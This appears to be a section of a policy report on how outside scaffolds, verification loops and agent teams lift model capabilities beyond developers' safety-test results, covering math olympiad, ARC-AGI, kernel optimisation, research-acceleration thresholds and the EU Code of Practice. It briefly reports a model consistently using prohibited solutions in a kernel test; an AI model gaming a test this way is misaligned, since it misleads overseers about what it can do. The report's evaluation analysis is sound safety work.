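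The gain may well be smaller in biology than in hacking. A hacking agent can check an attempt in seconds and try again, while many biological steps need slow physical work that software alone can't do. According to the same review, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their expertise and practical skill. But these reasons only make a smaller gain likely, so a developer can't use them to set a safety margin.

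## Mathematics and puzzles: loops that check and revise answers

In mathematics and puzzles, as in hacking, checking an answer usually takes much less work than finding one. In 2025, outsiders used this to raise the scores of models that developers had already released, by putting them in a loop that drafts an answer, looks for mistakes and revises. The safety frameworks don't set thresholds for these skills, so the results couldn't overturn a threshold judgment. But they give some idea of how large G, the gain from customers' scaffolds, can be when answers are easy to check, and how long developers take to catch up.

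### Five Olympiad problems out of six

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems over two days, and each answer must be a complete proof. In July 2025, the month of that year's contest, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems in their loop. By October they had the same result with Grok 4 and GPT-5. The loop uses one model throughout, without tools or web search:

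1. The model drafts a proof, under instructions to put rigor first and to present partial results instead of guessing.
2. It reviews and improves its draft. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and almost always ran out on the first one, so the second request gives it room to finish.
3. With a different prompt, the model grades the proof step by step and lists its faults without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that need more justification.
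4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes complaints that are wrong.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes five separate checks, and rejects one that still has serious faults after repeated revision.

Requiring five passes makes the loop strict. Suppose one check misses a fatal error 20% of the time and wrongly faults a good proof 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, a bad proof would pass all five 0.03% of the time (0.2^5) and a good one 59% of the time (0.9^5). Rejecting many good proofs is acceptable because the loop can start again. But a model probably overlooks the same flaw repeatedly, so bad proofs probably pass more often than this. Huang and Yang say the checks seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often.

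They compared their result with a test by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick a winner in a knockout tournament. Gemini's chosen proofs earned 13.3 of 42 points (31.6%). One grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament, so this baseline already included a useful scaffold. Gemini averaged zero points on Problem 2 in the tournament but solved it in the loop, which can repair a proof instead of only choosing among those already written.

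The comparison has two weaknesses. Huang and Yang ran their loop "some number of times" on each problem, so it may have used more computation than the 32 proofs did. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 also depended on hints (to use induction and analytic geometry), though the loop later solved both without hints, using more computation.

Different people also graded the two sets of proofs. MathArena had two expert judges mark each one. Huang and Yang published their proofs in full, but no IMO official graded them, so the "gold" in their title is their own assessment. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a reply from their side saying they had checked the solutions carefully themselves. Five perfect proofs earn 35 points, and Google's Thang Luong, quoted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025), pointed out that losing a single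 point would mean silver. He also argued that no one could claim a medal without using the IMO's unpublished marking guideline.

MathArena later provided much better evidence by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest held after the code came out. The model scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 3rd and 92nd among 434 human contestants. Because outsiders tested the same model both ways on new problems, most of the 37-point gain must come from the loop and the extra computation it used.

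Google's own entry in the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also solved five problems. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded it and awarded 35 points. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Deep Think only realised potential that released models already had. Huang and Yang's result supports that view, since they apparently used a set of prompts to get as many solutions from a released model as Google got from its advanced version.

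These results are now out of date. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

### Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. If a model writes its proposed rule as a program, a scaffold can check it with very little compute by running it on the example pairs, then return any mismatch to the model.

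The startup Poetiq built a loop that generates, criticises, refines and verifies answers without retraining the model. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3* reports that the company adapts the loop to new models within hours. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, verified Poetiq's result with Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) is the source for the costs of Poetiq's system and of Deep Think, Google's extended-thinking version of Gemini.

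| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 |

Poetiq's loop beat Google's own method of spending more computation on a puzzle at 40% of the price, but it cost 38 times as much as plain Gemini 3 Pro. Over 100 puzzles, the loop would cost about $2,976 more than the plain model and solve 23 more, or about $129 for each additional solution. That is a poor bargain for most customers, but an attacker might be willing to pay that much for a working exploit.

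Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 37.6% alone, so the gain didn't depend on one model. By late December, Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is for the public puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the verified 54%.

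Newer models soon scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 without Poetiq. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026, three months after the verified result. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Scores this high leave little room to measure what a scaffold adds to a leading model on this benchmark.

### Much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces static puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and the possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Players earn credit for completing levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, and lose credit for using more actions than people needed.

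Scaffolds have moved these scores further than any others in mathematics or puzzles.

| Model | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tycho, built for these games | Public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC Prize's | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | One using OpenAI's context features | Semi-private | 98.6% |

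In the first step, from 13.3% to 38.3%, the developer had the better scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in its own products, Sol tripled its score while writing a sixth as much. If OpenAI's safety tests use the same settings, then the developer's own score, S, already includes those 25 points.

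The remaining 62 points came from an outside scaffold, described in *Tycho* (2026). The model writes a small Python simulator of each game, checks it against what the game does and uses it to plan moves. *Tycho* stresses that the score doesn't separate Sol's ability from the effects of prompts, tools and a workflow designed for ARC-AGI-3. Several other outside scaffolds have also reached or approached 100% on the public games.

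Some published gaps are less reliable because they compare scores on different sets of games. Four Signals' *The Model Scored 30%. The Harness Scored 100%* (2026) attributes a 70-point gain for Claude Opus 5 entirely to NVIDIA's AVO scaffold, but the 100% is for public games, while the 30% appears to be an official score on games ARC Prize withholds. With ARC Prize's scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially, which suggests the public games are easier.

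Even so, differences between the games can't explain results like GPT-5.5's. The model scored 0.4% officially and 58.1% on the public games with the scaffold described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). A developer relying on the official score would have concluded that it could barely play the games.

A strong model may not need a separate verifier when the game responds to every move. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested Sol in a scaffold with and without a verification step, and it scored at or near 100% on most games either way. Easily obtained feedback evidently matters more than which part of the software uses it.

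According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark off limits but accepts general settings available to every customer. That rule is sensible for comparing models but wrong for a safety test, because an attacker can build a scaffold for a single task.

### Scaffolds that models revise themselves

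Tycho's designers knew what kind of game it would play. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether models could improve their own harnesses and whether the improvements would carry over to games they hadn't practised on. Both researchers, whose affiliations are Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover, had helped to build Tycho.

Each model wrote its own scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 and played five practice games with it. The model then received its scores, costs and logs and could revise the code. It went through this cycle twice, and no human edited the code. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on the practice games and on 20 others that the model had received no feedback on. They ran each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times.

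Scores rose by an average of 8.42 points on the practice games and 2.80 points on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the unseen games includes zero (−1.44 to 7.35), so the revisions may have had no average benefit there. The interval for the difference between the two gains excludes zero (1.78 to 9.77). That difference averaged 5.62 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement on the practice games did not carry over to the unseen ones.

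The average combines large gains and large losses. One Sol scaffold's score on the unseen games rose from 29.2 to 53.6 after its revisions changed how it used memory and actions. Another's fell from 44.0 to 22.0 when its revisions cut the cost of a game from $31 to $7. The models could have kept the existing code but never did. Choosing whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), but Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

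The study doesn't show that models are bad at building scaffolds. With 27 runs, it could reliably detect only average gains of about 6.5 points or more, and two revisions are very few. GPT-6 Astra's self-built scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Opus 5 averaged only 40 on the unseen games with its own final scaffolds, but reached 100 on the same games in Tycho. People could evidently build a much better scaffold for Opus 5 than it could build for itself, although Tycho's designers had used all the public games to choose between versions.

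Letting an agent improve its scaffold on the game it is playing seems to work better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that when the models could develop their own memory, skills and tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

An attacker who wants to break into one program can often tune a scaffold on a copy of it, and doesn't need the scaffold to work on anything else. A developer should therefore tune its test scaffold on the dangerous task itself.

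### What developers have since trained into their models

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general loops of this kind would move "behind the API", meaning that developers would build them into their own systems. It expected customers to keep an advantage in specialised knowledge and verifiers.

There is good evidence that developers now train models to do some of this work. Google said, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it trained its 2025 Olympiad model with new reinforcement learning methods and data about solving problems and proving theorems. Google did this before Huang and Yang published their loop, so it didn't copy them. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction.

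Astra's play also resembles the method that Tycho's designers had to prescribe. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in the plain scaffold, the model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planned from them. When it could keep its reasoning and use compaction, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, so a game-specific scaffold could add almost nothing to its score.

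It is harder to tell whether developers closed the gap by training models to check and revise, because newer models are better in many ways and some have probably seen similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's color codes correctly without being told what they were. The direct test would be to run Poetiq's loop, or Huang and Yang's, on a series of newer models with fresh problems of suitable difficulty and see whether the gain shrinks.

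On both ARC benchmarks, the outside scaffold led only briefly. GPT-5.4 Pro passed Poetiq's verified score in about three months, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks of the perfect public scores on ARC-AGI-3. A lead of a few months still matters under a framework that calls for new tests or reports every three to six months. Once a developer trains the behaviour into its next model, the gain counts towards S, and the developer's own tests are more likely to reveal it.

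## AI research tasks and teams of agents

Some AI research tasks are easy to check. A researcher who rewrites code to run faster, for example, can time both versions to see whether the change helped. Anthropic found a large elicitation gap in its own tests on a task of this kind.

### A better scaffold in the developer's own tests

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a test in which the model optimises kernels, which are small programs that do heavy arithmetic on a chip. Faster kernels let a company train more with the same hardware. Anthropic also estimated how long a human expert would need to reach various speed-ups.

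| Speed-up | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 4× | About 1 hour of expert work |
| 100× | The line Anthropic set for this test |
| 190× | Opus 4.6's best result in the standard scaffold |
| 200× | About 8 hours of expert work |
| 300× | About 40 hours of expert work |
| 427× | Opus 4.6's best result in an experimental scaffold |

The model's best result in the experimental scaffold was 2.25 times its best in the standard one. The gap is wider when measured in human effort, with just under 8 hours of human work in the standard scaffold and more than 40 in the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign of "capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations".

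Both figures are best results. Using the best attempt is fair in itself, since anyone can time the code and keep the fastest version, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the model had in the experimental scaffold or how that scaffold worked. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used prohibited solutions in two parts of a kernel test, and doesn't say whether this affected the 427× result.

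Comparing Opus 4.6 with a later model gives some idea of how much the scaffold helped. According to notes published under the title *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, reached 399× on the same task. Opus 4.6 had already done slightly better with the experimental scaffold two months before Anthropic reported that result.

Opus 4.6 had already crossed the line for this test in the standard scaffold, with an average speed-up above 100×. It had also passed most of Anthropic's other automated research tests, so the company no longer considered them useful for ruling anything out. In one of them, the model had to write a scaffold that made a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, better at a text-based task. Opus 4.6's best score was 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9 that Anthropic equates with 8 hours of expert work. This fits the earlier finding that models can write useful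 scaffolds for other models.

Opus 4.6 narrowly failed a test based on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 21.24 on average, and the threshold was 22.5. The gap of 2.8 percentage points is smaller than the 5 points a developer should allow for when customers swap one good coding scaffold for another. However, the threshold marked only an early checkpoint, and Anthropic had already taken the precautions that came with it.

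### Sixteen opinions about scaffolds

To reach the threshold in force at the time, a model had to be able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A 427× speed-up of one kind of code falls far short of that. If a researcher spent 5% of the week on kernels, a model that did all of that work instantly would make the researcher only about 5% more productive (1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05).

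Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. It was in effect asking them to forecast G.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five, some of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic therefore reports the result as 0 of 16.

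Checking contradictory answers is reasonable, but the system card describes no similar check on the eleven who said no. Some of them may also have misread the question, and following up with only one side can change the result in only one direction. Several respondents also thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but was held back by context, tools and scaffolding, which would take significant effort to fix. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its reasons included the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

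Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but placed it in a "gray zone" because it was unclear how far below the threshold the model was. Anthropic also thought it very likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

A mistake would have had limited consequences, because crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic already met and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. In effect, it treated the model as though it might have crossed the threshold, as it had done with Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold.

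### Judging the rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets a much higher threshold for AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

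Anthropic's second condition is that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because they would still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips.

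Applying the test has proved difficult. In its public Risk Report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a true value above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

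METR then spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it's unclear whether the rate has doubled. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

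Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic says it did so because the details could speed up other developers.

### Does watching real use avoid the scaffold problem?

A test of the rate of progress has one advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on a test team guessing which scaffold a good user would build. Anthropic's researchers use whatever tools work best, spend large budgets, and have every reason to get the most out of the models. If a better scaffold makes them faster, the gain should eventually show up in their results, so nobody has to estimate G for work inside the company.

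But scaffolds still affect the measurement, because the index consists of benchmark scores and each score depends on how well somebody ran the model. Suppose three models released a year apart have true scores of 100, 110 and 120, so progress is steady. If weak elicitation lowers the middle model's measured score by three points, to 107, the yearly gains appear to be 7 and 13, and progress seems to have sped up by a factor of almost 1.9.

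This problem may not be only hypothetical. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The earlier figures could be too low because the older models were poorly elicited, and running those models again in a current scaffold would help test this.

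The scaffold problem affects the condition about replacing staff more. This condition concerns what the models "would be able to" do, so failing to replace anyone today doesn't prove that they couldn't with better software around them. The condition also limits cost. If a team of agents could do what the researchers do at eight times their cost, the models would not meet the condition, but a scaffold that halved the number of tokens would bring them within the limit. Efficiency gains by customers can therefore matter as much as gains in skill.

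Monitoring only the developer's own use of a model also misses what other organizations do with it. A rival company or a state laboratory could build a better research scaffold around a Claude model and speed up its own work without affecting Anthropic's figures. This gap matters less for AI research than for hacking, because few customers have the enormous computing power needed to turn research skill into a stronger model. Anthropic's rate of progress is weak evidence of how much the model could speed up research at the few that do.

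The measurement can also come late, because faster progress shows up only once the resulting models exist. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed, and in November the company used that provision to declare the threshold met. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had still described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends.

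### A thousand agents and one theorem

The kernel result came from changing the scaffold on one task. Developers and customers now also run teams of agents for days, which changes the number of agents, the budget and how the agents share what they learn.

The largest documented example is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic has produced twice. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean.

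The first run, in August 2026, took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, in a scaffold that combined Claude Code with the Prove2Me platform. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can split a statement into parts, and other agents can look up which parts are ready to work on.

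Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Before agents started work on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

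*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the second run, which used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens.

The scaffold used general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and Lean, but no internet access. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts. Helpers claimed tasks in a shared database and left notes there for each other. They wrote their proofs on separate copies of the project and submitted them to a common version, where a grader checked them. The scaffold also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

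A third of 6 billion is 2 billion output tokens, or about 2 million per agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so these would cost about $80,000. The full bill at public prices would be higher, because the agents also had to read their instructions, files and one another's notes, but a company or a government could easily pay it. The run was also far bigger than the public hacking tests with the largest token limits, in which AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, including input.

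The second run does not show how much the new scaffold or the larger team added. Anthropic also changed the model and gave the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the argument, and 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a proof) from the first run. Having a list of milestones at the start makes a team's job much easier than having to find them.

No one is likely to run a single agent for comparison either. One agent would need more than three years of continuous work to match the 28,700 hours that the 1,000 agents would have put in if they had all worked throughout.

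The failures before the first run are better evidence of the scaffold's effect. Martin and colleagues report that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together, and that moving to Prove2Me solved the problem. If those attempts used the same model, the scaffold made the difference between no proof and a complete one. A developer that had tested the model only in the earlier scaffold would have concluded that the model could not complete a project of this size.

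Hardware also limited the team. When the agents shared one machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs. A tester could easily blame the model when such a run fails.

### Teams compared with single agents

Formal proof suits a large team of agents unusually well because it splits into thousands of pieces, and the proof checker Lean can verify each one. Agents can then build on each other's work without having to trust it. Most projects lack a checker this reliable, and teams do less well on them. Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. They produced about 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, but those figures don't show how far one agent would have gotten for the same money.

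Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both alone and as teams on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building software. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports that the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium reasoning effort. Vals AI suggests that customers weigh a team against paying for more reasoning by one agent.

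Adding agents can make a team less efficient. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported that as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their work made it into the shared project. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate well when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble working as equals with no hierarchy. The Fermat team had a lead, which may be part of why it could grow to 1,000 agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that swarms of agents will dramatically increase what AI can do, and the Vals AI result gives that view some support for ordinary software.

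Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had earlier set a long-running swarm of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The company's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an older version of its swarm with a newer one on another large project, rebuilding the database program SQLite. The newer swarm coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Because both versions were teams, the comparison shows how much a team's design matters, but not how much a team adds to one agent.

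A team can also mix expensive and cheap models. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for a team in which Fable 5 plans the work and the smaller Sonnet 5 carries it out. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the pair reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. A customer could therefore make two attempts with the pair for slightly less than the price of one with Fable 5 alone.

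| Team | Compared with | What changed besides the size of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents on the same theorem | Model, scaffold and starting material |
| Cursor's newer swarm on SQLite | Cursor's older swarm | Coordination |
| Vals AI's teams | One agent with the same model | Total cost |
| Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 alone | The model doing most of the work |

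On this evidence, a developer shouldn't assume that G grows with the number of agents. A team seems to help most when the job is too big for one agent to finish in reasonable time, the parts are separable and a program can check each part. Some dangerous work fits that description, such as searching a large body of code for flaws and testing each one. Much AI research doesn't, because choosing which experiment to run is hard to divide and results may take days. Opus 4.6's reviewers at Anthropic complained that it lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans, and additional copies of the model would probably have the same faults.

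### Teams in tests before release

Developers have begun to test teams of agents before release, but not consistently as part of their threshold tests. For the research tests on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it gave the model tools, refined prompts, external memory and a chance to reflect on its work, but it doesn't mention running several agents together. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on hardened software, by contrast, allowed up to 64 subagents.

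Anthropic ran its thousand-agent team while testing Fable 5.2 before release, so in this case the developer reached that scale before its customers could. The run was a demonstration in mathematics, and a similar run on machine learning experiments would be much better evidence about the research threshold.

METR (2026) tested the same model, under the name Mythos 5.2, before release. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. It based its view of the model's abilities mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic's staff. The staff's experience is useful because they can report on work with teams of agents that no outside tester has the budget to repeat.

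Anthropic's current policy partly covers teams of research agents. Its Risk Reports must include any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not the model is public. The policy has no similar rule for customers who use a released model this way. The developer of a closed model could at least notice such customers, since a thousand agents would send billions of tokens through its servers. Once a model's weights are public, a customer can run the same team on private hardware, where the developer can't see it.

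## What the EU Code of Practice and evaluation guidance ask for

Under company frameworks, each developer decides how much allowance to make for scaffolds that customers build. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models also have legal duties, and the official guidance on meeting them mentions scaffolds.

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as weapons attacks or major cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act by other means. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

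### Matching attackers and customers

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets two minimum standards for elicitation. A developer must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under study. It must also "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

The first standard resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, and it depends on which attackers the developer considers. The chapter describes one group in detail, though for the separate purpose of protecting models from theft. The group has about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If a developer assumed the same attackers in its hacking tests, they could afford more than 10,000 full runs of AISI's cyber range at $85 each, compared with the ten that AISI made with Claude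 Opus 4.6.

The second standard is more unusual, because it covers ordinary customers. The developer has to consider software planned for the new model. It also has to consider software that people already use with similar models, if it knows about that software and can't rule out the same use of its own model. XBOW was running its hacking agent on Claude Sonnet and Gemini before GPT-5 came out. On a natural reading, a developer that knew this would have had to test GPT-5 with equivalent scaffolding. But "equivalent" is loose enough that someone still has to decide whether a command line with standard hacking tools is equivalent to a platform with a coordinator and validators.

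Neither standard covers a scaffold that nobody has built yet. To allow for such scaffolds, the Code requires a safety margin that takes into account improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". These are most of the things that make G, the gain from customers' scaffolds, hard to forecast. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but historical accuracy helps in judging whether a margin is large enough. Suppose a developer allowed 5 points for customers' gains on each of four earlier models, and customers then gained 2, 6, 9 and 18 points. The allowance was large enough only once, so the developer would have trouble defending another 5 points for its next model.

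Under the Code, testers should also have enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find software faults that lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for testing most risks with most methods. The requirement to look for faults may be more useful than its place in an appendix suggests, since a bad adapter lowered GLM 5.1's score on ordinary software tasks by about 52 points.

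The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported when the Code was new. The methods it lists include flexible token limits and several attempts per question. Both are good practices, but a developer can adopt them without trying any scaffold from outside the company.

### Reassessment after release

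The Code goes further than the company frameworks in addressing old models in new scaffolds. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if other events materially undermine the explanation. The Code's examples of such events include new tools, more computation per task and changes in how people integrate the model into other software.

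A customer's scaffold can therefore trigger a new assessment even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but a test in a much weaker scaffold would be hard to call appropriate.

The duty to assess a change starts only when the developer becomes aware of it, and the developer then has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. If the developer deliberately makes a change itself, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change, but nobody can make customers wait for an assessment before they release theirs.

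For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires an updated report at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" have not changed. The Code counts access to tools and computation among a model's affordances, so this exception should not apply when customers have much better scaffolds, even if the model's weights are the same.

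A weaker exception lets a developer skip the six-monthly update, and outside testing too, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, and the developer must know of no other reason for concern. GPT-5's tie with o3 on OpenAI's hacking puzzles shows how little such scores can prove. GPT-5 probably wouldn't have qualified, though, because it was better than o3 at many other things.

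### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

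The European Commission has the power to test models. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Commission could hire people who build hacking agents and have them run a model in a stronger scaffold than the developer used.

None of its publicly reported actions concerns a customer's scaffold, or whether a developer's tests elicited enough of a model's capabilities. Its first requests for information, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describing requests about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models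 are used". Of these topics, external evaluation and monitoring are the closest to the scaffold problem.

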